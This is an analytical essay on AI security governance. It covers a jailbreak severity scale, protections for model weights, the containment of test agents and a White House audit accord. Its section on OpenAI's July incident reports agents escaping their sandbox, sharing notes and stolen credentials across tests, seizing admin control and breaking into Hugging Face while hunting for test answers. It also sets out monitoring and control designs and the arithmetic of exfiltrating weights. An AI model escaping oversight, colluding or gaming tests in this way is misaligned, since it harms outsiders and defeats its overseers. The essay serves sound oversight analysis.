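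This jailbreak would score at or near the top on all four criteria, so it should be CJS-4. Sean Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a similar example, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic gives the lowest rating, CJS-0, to a simple database attack of the kind found in ordinary tutorials.

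If a researcher had instead spent months finding the prompt and told only Anthropic, the discoverability score would be zero and the total would be lower. The prompt would still be just as useful to any criminal who later obtained it. Low discoverability gives Anthropic time to prepare a fix, but the score could rise quickly if someone leaked the technique.

The four criteria also omit whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Anthropic's example of the most urgent case depends on active use, so a scorer would have to use discretion to raise the level on that basis. Otherwise, a secret technique that one intelligence agency was using against hospitals might score lower than a public one that nobody had used to cause harm.

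### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic wants a common way to discuss how bad a jailbreak is, and it cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, which lets software makers, customers and regulators discuss a flaw's severity in the same terms.

A CJS score depends on what else is available at the time of scoring, whereas a CVSS severity score describes the flaw itself and does not fall just because more tools can detect it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same output today would be CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

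CVSS has also been misused in a way that could happen again. According to Resilient Cyber, the federal government for years relied mainly on the severity score to decide how quickly agencies had to repair a flaw. The score did not account for whether attackers were using the flaw or whether the affected system was exposed to the internet. CISA has replaced those rules with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. Security teams can also consult a separate system that estimates how likely someone is to exploit a flaw within 30 days.

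The draft CJS scale has a similar gap, since none of its four criteria covers what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A company deploying agents would need to add its own assessment, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most companies would, because most never did so with CVSS.

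### A moving baseline

Measuring jailbreaks against current tools makes sense for deciding what to block. Blocking Fable from finding a flaw that a free model can find hinders defenders and barely slows attackers. In February, the industry group Frontier Model Forum made the related point in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that capabilities considered advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

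But a jailbreak's score can fall even as the total danger grows. If a rival released a model with Mythos-level hacking skill and no safeguards, many Fable jailbreaks would drop to CJS-0 because attackers could use the rival's model instead. Each developer could correctly report that its own jailbreaks added little, so officials would need to track the baseline as well as the individual scores.

They would also need to decide what belongs in the baseline. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with widely available tools, including weaker AI models, but some of those models have safeguards too. If GPT-5.5 could match Fable only after being jailbroken, including it in the baseline would make the Fable jailbreak seem less severe just because another model's safeguards had also failed. Anthropic also tested its own earlier Claude models for comparison, so each model it releases can lower the severity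 assigned to jailbreaks of the next. Publishing the comparison models, prompts, and settings would let outsiders check for both problems.

### Who does the scoring

Different experts may give the same jailbreak different scores. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change the risk in one attack scenario. They made two rounds of estimates and discussed their disagreements in between, and the experts' confidence varied greatly. This is only indirect evidence, because they weren't scoring jailbreaks. A direct test would be to have several teams score the same jailbreaks and compare the CJS levels they assign. Anthropic did not report such a test with its draft.

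The larger problem is that developers score the severity of jailbreaks of their own models. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, head of the testing organisation FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to boast that their models withstand outside attacks. FAR.AI tests models for many developers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity.

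Anthropic's rule against lowering a total offers limited protection, because the company also assigns the points. Outsiders couldn't tell from the result whether it had reached CJS-0 honestly or by choosing easy comparison tasks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside organisation to receive and score jailbreaks, as a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has done with reports of software flaws since 1988.

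An outside scorer also needs both sides' trust. Kahn describes an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic's decision to consult her may have worsened relations. Her reasoning about the code does not depend on her politics, but it did not persuade the officials who had to act on it.

Anthropic has made it easier for outsiders to find evidence against its scores. Under its reporting programme for Fable's cyber jailbreaks, anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but the programme doesn't pay them. Anthropic's separate programme for biological, chemical and nuclear risks still requires confidentiality.

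### Adoption and rival scales since July

The draft had attracted some support by early August but showed no sign of general adoption. Barton-Cooper and Gleave endorsed it on 3 August and urged other developers to join the work. Neither OpenAI nor CAISI appeared to have publicly adopted, revised or rejected it by then. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to write it, but this did not commit them to using it for their own models. Google DeepMind excluded jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws, and Google argued that such programmes were the wrong way to handle jailbreaks.

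OpenAI's position matters because its models have had serious jailbreaks too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. It would seem to score higher than Amazon's finding on breadth alone, but outsiders can't estimate the capability gain without details of what the model produced. OpenAI's bounty programme for biological risks uses criteria that researchers cannot see.

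Other groups have proposed different scales. The AI security group 0DIN rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 based on how much prohibited content the model produces (Thal 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). That is easier to measure than capability gain, but a jailbreak could score high even if the model only repeats information from a library book. OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation, is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The project's members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber, whose writer is also a member, considers this system the most natural place for a jailbreak scale.

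In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) shortly before Anthropic's draft, Ben Hayum proposed that the government score jailbreaks. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it. Three of his four criteria resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are and how widely available it is. The fourth is depth, meaning whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task.

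Depth would have been useful for assessing Fable. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute developed a Fable jailbreak that worked in single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-step tasks performed by agents within days. Hayum also lists possible government responses, from requiring a patch to restricting access to verified users or ending public access, with stronger measures for higher risks. He does not match these responses to particular scores, so officials and developers would still have to agree on how severe a jailbreak must be before a model goes offline.

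## Securing model weights and test environments

Jailbreaks matter for people who use a model through its developer, but a thief with a copy of the weights hardly needs one, so developers have to protect the weights themselves. They also have to keep the AI agents they are testing inside the test environment, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. Both tasks involve controlling what leaves the developer's data centre, but a thief usually has to break in first, while an agent starts inside with tools the developer gave it.

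### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for protection against theft comes from the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids most of the cost of building a model. It cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens produced by a finished model. RAND also considered weights easier to protect than some other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's basic design, but the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file.

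RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. Its report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The experts estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each attack, and RAND roughly averaged their answers. RAND also looked for real examples of each attack on other computer systems, but the security levels depend on expert judgement rather than a record of weight thefts.

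| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation | Main measures (simplified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Passwords, software updates and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Standard industry practice throughout the company, such as encryption and staff training |
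| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, checks on insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organisations, mostly states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Weights that stay encrypted even while in use, stronger isolation, stricter vetting |
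| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, purpose-built secure hardware |

Each level builds on the one below. Suppose a criminal group tricks a researcher into giving up a password. At SL2, the group might find a copy of the weights that the researcher's account can download. At SL3, the account can send requests to the model but can't copy the weights, and the company monitors the few machines that hold them. At SL4, even an administrator of those machines should see only encrypted data, because the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area.

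SL5, the top security level, is still mostly a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a standard for it, was published in May. It describes SL5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers, which is not a guarantee. The think tank IFP wants the White House to coordinate two to three years of work across several departments on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. If that much government help is necessary, a developer probably cannot reach SL5 alone.

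RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, but capable AI agents let a small group do more. After the July incident, OpenAI warned in its technical report that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Ten criminals with a strong hacking model may be able to attempt attacks that previously took a much larger team. A company that built its defences to RAND's 2024 description of SL3 may therefore need stronger ones to stop the same criminals today.

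### How long it takes to copy a trillion parameters

The large size of the weights gives defenders an advantage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or about 1 terabyte. The time a thief needs to send it out is the file size divided by the transfer speed:

- At 100 megabytes a second, the transfer takes 10,000 seconds, or just under 2.8 hours.
- At 1 megabyte a second, it takes 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

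A thief with a fast connection could copy a model's weights overnight. If the developer caps the speed of outgoing data low enough, copying them would take more than a week, giving its security team time to notice the unusual transfer and stop it.

The cap helps only if someone notices the theft before the copying is finished. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The agents were looking for answers to their test, but a thief copying 1 megabyte a second for those 11 days would have taken about 95 per cent of the file.

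A thief could cut the transfer to a little over a day by using ten separate routes at 1 megabyte a second each, and could halve that time by compressing each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality. The developer therefore has to limit the combined traffic on all routes, including backups and links to other data centres, and prevent any one administrator from raising the limit. But 1 megabyte a second carries only a few hundred thousand tokens of text each second, and a large service sends its customers more than that in total, so the developer must separate ordinary answers from other traffic or cap each group of machines.

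An insider who can reach the right machine could avoid the network altogether by carrying a terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive. Rivals can also imitate a model by training on its answers, which leave the data centre legitimately. A cap on outbound data does little to protect the research ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some ideas.

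### What developers say they have reached

Developers publish some of their controls but rarely claim a RAND level. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model at the time, including two-person approval for access to the weights and an early form of the cap on outgoing data. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. This target resembles SL3 but is narrower, because RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal syndicates.

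OpenAI was strengthening its internal controls by April 2026, including those against insiders, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). In November OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's own defences. The researchers may find weaknesses that staff have missed, although OpenAI chose the firm and will presumably decide what to publish.

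Other companies have promised security measures in general policies. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the testing organisation METR. These policies call for stronger precautions as models gain more dangerous capabilities, so a company may not have to add much security until it decides that its model has crossed a capability threshold.

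Insiders have said little publicly, but their comments suggest that security practices have been uneven. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. The speaker expected developers to move the weights into data centres, and gave a personal estimate of the industry's security level because no company had published its own.

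### How OpenAI's agents got out

Before July, OpenAI ran each agent in a container, a separate compartment on a larger computer, and controlled the container's network connection separately. Most of the agents' work still required ordinary software packages. OpenAI supplied these through a shared internal service, which it treated as a safer substitute for internet access.

The agents found flaws in the shared service that its makers didn't know about and used them to reach the internet. Many tests also used the same login for the service, which let agents in supposedly separate tests leave each other notes containing requests, tools and stolen passwords. OpenAI had planned for agents that tried to reach forbidden sites, but not for agents that shared their discoveries with each other.

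Staff had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging notes and getting disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the service failed in early July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. The next day, the agents used a different flaw to get out of the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

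The test also encouraged the agents to look for a way out. It contained 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no model had correctly solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. Agents that could not solve a task honestly kept searching for the answer elsewhere. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training, which made the behaviour more likely.

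Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, conceded that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models (Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*). That explains why the sandbox, or isolated test environment, was too weak, but not why the test continued after the June alert. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the notes at the time. A stronger sandbox would have helped, as would a rule requiring staff to stop the test when they saw agents working together through an unauthorised channel.

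During a cyber test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents in a few runs took sustained action against real people outside the test. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they had the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluations at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

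### New requirements for containment

OpenAI has since changed its rules, first in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and then in the August technical report. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for similar incidents. The table matches the July failures with both sets of measures. Its descriptions of the federal practices come from press summaries, mainly The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

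| Failure at OpenAI | OpenAI's new measure | Federal practice |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service offered an indirect route to the internet | Isolate, restrict or replace such services, and add two separate layers of network control | Allow only listed connections, through a monitored gateway |
| Separate tests shared a login | Reduce standing access rights | Give each agent only the access its task needs, and use single-use infrastructure where possible |
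| Staff saw an alert but let the test run | Pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | Write shutdown policies for unintended activity and failed controls |
| Tests resumed while another route out remained | Use AI models to attack the environment regularly | Check monitoring, network limits and shutdown tools before restarting |

OpenAI's monitoring now begins with small detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which read the model's available reasoning and actions. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after it knew what the attack looked like. A new kind of attack could be harder to recognise.

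By November, OpenAI had decided to train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes running agents inside virtual machines, which separate them more strongly from the underlying computer, and cutting the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models regularly try to escape these environments. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone and also monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools.

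OpenAI's own tests support that caution. Agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network limits. In another test, GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-scope service alone 99.93 per cent of the time without special safety instructions, which works out to about seven attacks in 10,000 runs. OpenAI recorded no attacks when it included the instructions.

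### US government guidance

Most earlier federal guidance covered AI systems in general. In March 2025 NIST completed a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. In May the NSA and partner agencies advised organisations on protecting the data they use to train and run AI. In August NIST proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including development. These documents can help a security team choose controls, but none specifies which attackers a frontier developer should protect its weights against.

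The October practices relate more closely to the problem OpenAI had in July. NIST drew on its standard advice for handling computer incidents and on CAISI's experience of running secure tests. Members of an industry group that works with NIST also gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one.

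OpenAI's early warnings show how the two definitions might work. On 8 May an agent tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed, which would probably count as a near-miss. On 26 May agents succeeded, which looks like a control incident even though Hugging Face's systems were unharmed. The October practices would have encouraged OpenAI to share information about both events with CAISI and the NSA, six weeks or more before the Hugging Face break-in.

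As National Law Review explains, an action does not count as "uninstructed" if an outside attacker planted the instruction. A hijacked agent that copied a company's weights would therefore fall mainly under ordinary cybersecurity rules. The same defences would still help, since the agencies advise operators to watch closely for any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

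The practices leave developers plenty of discretion. Under them, operators should start or resume a test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, but the published summaries don't include a maximum acceptable risk. A company could follow the October advice and still decide that a test could continue, as OpenAI's responders did in June. Approval by senior leaders would at least make clear who was responsible.

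### OpenAI's blueprint and the British institute's paper

Two documents published nine days apart in October propose different ways to spread these practices. In its blueprint of 21 October, OpenAI argued that governments should require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build products with them, and users to secure the systems they each control. It based part of its case on the July incident.

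On 12 October, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model, and that several existing safety practices have fallen behind. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the paper as guidance on gaps during training and evaluation. The institute wants to develop better practices with companies and thinks they could later inform formal standards, but it is explicitly not asking for mandatory requirements.

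OpenAI wants governments to impose legal duties, while the government institute wants to begin with voluntary work. OpenAI has a commercial reason for its position, because it has already paid for many of these controls and a legal duty would make its rivals pay too. Its proposal could still be right, because a developer that spends too little on security can harm outsiders, as OpenAI harmed Hugging Face, and those outsiders have no say in that spending.

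The institute's approach makes more sense where nobody yet knows which controls work. Its incident showed that experienced evaluators were still learning how to contain agents. A detailed rule written in June might have required containers that proved too weak in July. Governments could combine the two approaches by requiring an outcome, such as preventing agents from reaching the open internet, and leaving the technical method to guidance they can update quickly.

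### The government's own copy

Giving government agencies early access to models creates the same security problems outside the company. The June White House order requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for this access, but neither the published text nor press accounts of the framework specify how strong those protections must be.

If officials access a model by sending requests to the developer's servers, the government needs no copy of the weights. But if they need the weights on a classified network, a thief has a second place to steal them from. A developer that had reached SL4 would gain little from its extra spending if an agency stored the same weights at SL2.

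Classified networks have vetted staff and are separate from the internet, but intelligence agencies have lost valuable tools before. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and criminals later used some of them in damaging attacks. Rules for insiders also matter because an evaluator might need wide access to test a model properly. Agencies could reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve any copying of the weights and by deleting the government's copy after the review.

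Test results need protection too. A file describing a serious jailbreak or an unrepaired flaw might be only a few pages long, so a cap on outgoing data would not stop it from leaking. Officials also need to contain any agent they test. The order's list of requirements doesn't mention containment directly, although "cybersecurity" might cover it.

### Cost and slower research

OpenAI has given the clearest public account of how much computing power and time stronger containment takes. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, although the figure varies widely. The company also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards.

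Research slowed as well. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work separately. In mid-August, many training and testing jobs for its Astra model were still waiting to move to the stricter environment. OpenAI moved safety work first because restrictions that slow dangerous experiments can also delay safety research.

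Protection against theft can also slow research. Researchers often learn by examining or changing weights directly, and every approval or isolated machine adds delay. Thiergart and colleagues argue that security standards for AI data centres should also protect productivity. This matters for security too, because employees who find a secure system too slow may look for ways around it.

Some of OpenAI's delay came from adding controls to systems already in use. A developer that builds controls in from the start may lose less time, but it has to pay for them before it has had an incident of its own. That is hard to justify to investors if competitors are spending on larger models instead.

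### Checking a claimed level

Outsiders have no public way to verify that a developer has reached a particular RAND level. If a company published its full list of controls, attackers would read it too. Certificates and reports can confirm that a control exists without showing whether a determined team could get past it. The outside audits in the September accord might help, depending on what the auditors test and publish.

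The absence of detected thefts is weak evidence that a company's model weights are secure. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original file in place, so a company with poor monitoring may not notice. OpenAI took until 19 July to notice agents that were making little effort to hide from its staff, and a foreign intelligence service would be far more careful.

RAND's descriptions of attackers suggest a useful test for the lower levels. A developer claiming SL3 could hire ten outside professionals, give them $1 million and several months, and let an independent body publish whether they reached the weights. It could run a second test in which the attackers start with an ordinary employee's access, since SL3 is also supposed to stop insiders. One failed attack would not prove the company secure, but it would give the public better evidence than the company's own claim. A full test of SL5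 is impractical because it would take a thousand specialists, several years and up to a billion dollars.

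## Internal controls and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models and to have an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. On 3 December, they and administration officials set the first deadlines. The Accord does not specify what standard the auditors should use, and the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for their own minimum standards.

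### The four points

Some of the press uses the Accord's subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is a page of text and a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories describe four "layers of controls and audits", quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

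1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. This covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
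3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The hacking clause followed several incidents at the signatories' companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outsiders' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

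Greg Brockman signed the "super intelligence" accord for OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The pact's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States (CFIUS), says any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could prove a company had broken a commitment worded that way. He finds the firmer "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards. However, the signatories also wrote that "each of our companies are committed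 to doing this", so they did promise the controls and audits, though vaguely, as well as endorse them.

It is also unclear how the first point applies to open-weight models, because developers can monitor a model "during deployment" only if they host it.

### The December deadlines

CNA (2026) and the Russian state outlet Sputnik both quote the statement the White House issued after the 3 December meeting. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) has the longest quotation about the technical controls. The wording is stronger for some steps than for others.

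| Deadline | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" | The companies "agreed" in CNA's paraphrase and "pledged" in Sputnik's |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | "Agreed to announce" (White House) |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls | "Committed to having in place" (White House) |
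| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" (White House) |

None of these steps is legally enforceable. Companies are committed to having minimum standards by 1 February, but that date is only a target for their board committees to meet, so a late meeting wouldn't break a promise.

The order of the steps is awkward because an auditor hired in December will have to agree on a scope and a price before the minimum standards are due. The companies must announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year, but the quoted passages give no date by which the controls must work, so a board committee that meets in January may be reviewing plans rather than working controls.

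The December roadmap is also narrower than the September Accord in one respect. In the Accord, the companies promised to monitor both capabilities and alignment, while the roadmap covers controls that monitor alignment. A model can be very good at hacking and still do only what its developer wants, so monitoring alignment alone could miss a dangerous new skill.

### How an auditor would check one rule

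An audit compares what a company does with written criteria. Suppose a developer adopts OpenAI's new rule that staff pause a test unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Before an auditor can check whether staff follow the rule, the developer must specify when the 30 minutes start, who may declare an alert false and what proof they need.

The rule could be badly designed or badly followed. If an agent can break into another company in ten minutes, the design is poor even if staff always meet the deadline. If staff often take two hours, they are not following the rule. Depending on the contract, an auditor can examine both the rule's design and whether staff follow it, or only whether they follow it.

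Next the auditor gathers evidence. Suppose the monitoring software raised 400 alerts in six months, and the auditor picks 60 at random and traces each one through logs, messages and interviews. If staff had mishandled 20 of the 400, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that the sample included none of those 20. If they had mishandled one, the chance of missing it would be 85 per cent.

Accountants can often accept those odds because a single wrong invoice rarely matters. But misjudging an alert at an AI developer can matter a great deal, as it did before the Hugging Face break-in. Auditors of AI developers should therefore examine every serious alert, and could also trigger a few fake ones to see how staff respond.

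Auditors need access to do this work. If the developer supplies the list of alerts, the auditor has to compare it with the monitoring system's own records, because a random sample from the list would miss any alert that someone left off. The auditor may also need to talk to engineers without their managers present, test the model with its safeguards off, and see how the company uses unreleased models internally. The Accord's four points give the auditor no right to any of this, so each company will negotiate access privately. Some limits are reasonable, since an auditor with wide access could leak weights or a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed.

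Finally, the auditor writes an opinion on whether the company met the criteria. Financial auditors can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that lists exceptions, or an adverse one. They can also decline to give an opinion if they can't get enough evidence, which warns readers that the company's records may be incomplete. The four points don't prescribe any form of opinion for AI auditors.

Under the fourth point, the auditor's report goes to the board committee. The signatories did not promise to publish it or send it to the government, so a hospital that relies on one of these models might never learn that the auditor found a serious problem. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, the Accord puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets no penalties.

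### Controls that work "as intended"

The biggest gap is in the criteria. Under the third point, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. A company that intended only to record its agents' internet traffic, without anyone reading the records, could pass.

An audit of OpenAI in early 2026 might have had the same weakness, because the auditor might have given a clean opinion after confirming that the containers and the shared software service were in place. To find the flaws that later let the agents out, the auditor would probably have had to question the design or attack it.

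Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the Accord still lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a similar point to the BBC. The AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted that the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes both Weatherall and Jarovsky.

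The phrase "auditor or evaluator" in the third point also lets a company choose to hire only one of the two, although a thorough assessment needs the skills of both. An auditor mainly examines a company's procedures and records, while an evaluator tests the model itself. An auditor might confirm that staff followed every procedure without noticing that the model can get around those procedures, and an evaluator might find that the model is dangerous without seeing how staff respond to alerts.

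The minimum standards due in January may fill some of these gaps. But the White House calls them "internal" standards, so it is unclear whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own. Business Standard notes that the Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. If each company writes its own standards, it could pass an audit by choosing easy ones, and board members and customers could not compare results across companies.

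The companies could draw on the October federal practices and RAND's security levels to write a shared standard. Neither is precise enough to audit against as written, but both would give the auditor something to check besides the company's intentions.

### What the law adds to a financial audit

Banks, manufacturers and listed companies routinely pay outsiders to test their controls, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own work. National Law Review describes the Accord as an endorsement of that idea by some of the world's largest technology companies. However, US law sets many of the terms of a listed company's financial audit, and the Accord lacks much of what that law provides.

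Congress added many of the current rules after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work, which gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling their clients many kinds of consulting and created an oversight board to inspect audit firms. It also required auditors of larger listed companies to report on the internal controls behind the accounts, which is the closest legal equivalent to the Accord's third point.

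| Question | Financial audit of a listed US company | Audit under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| What are the criteria? | Accounting rules recognised by the Securities and Exchange Commission | The company's own intentions, until the signatories agree on standards |
| Who may do it? | Firms registered with the oversight board | Any "auditor or evaluator" |
| What counts as independent? | Limits on consulting and on owning the client's shares; regular rotation of lead partners | Not defined |
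| Who reads the opinion? | Anyone, in the company's annual report | The board committee |
| What if the auditor is careless? | Regulators can punish the firm, and investors can sometimes sue | Whatever the contract and general law provide |

In both systems the company pays its auditor, and an auditor that objects too often may lose the client. Auditors in finance still have a reason to object because they face legal penalties. Under the Accord, a developer can look for a more lenient auditor, which risks little beyond its reputation.

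Copying the financial rules would not solve the problem of measurement. Accountants measure nearly everything in money and have had decades to agree on how to do it, but AI researchers have no comparable unit for alignment. Even an expert, honest auditor with full legal protection could struggle to say how well aligned a model is. The first useful audits may therefore check compliance with simple rules, such as a requirement that staff answer alerts within 30 minutes.

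### Which auditors the companies have named

The Accord names no auditors, and neither CNA nor Sputnik identifies one in its report on the December meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors is 28 days after that meeting. OpenAI's work with the security firm Cathedral could give an auditor useful evidence, but it involves attacking the company's defences, which is a narrower job than judging whether all of its controls work.

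Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for the profession, partly because careless competitors can undercut auditors who do the work properly. Both writers would profit from a larger market that is harder for competitors to enter. Their concern is still reasonable, because a careful audit costs more than a superficial one and a customer who never sees the report can't tell which one was done.

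### Outside evaluators inside the company

An annual audit would have missed most of what happened at OpenAI between May and July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government require every American frontier developer to have permanent evaluators embedded in the company, along with audits and more transparency. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for a law. Nautilus reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and made the same commitment. Elon Musk endorsed the proposal, posting "Dario is right", but his post made no specific commitment for xAI.

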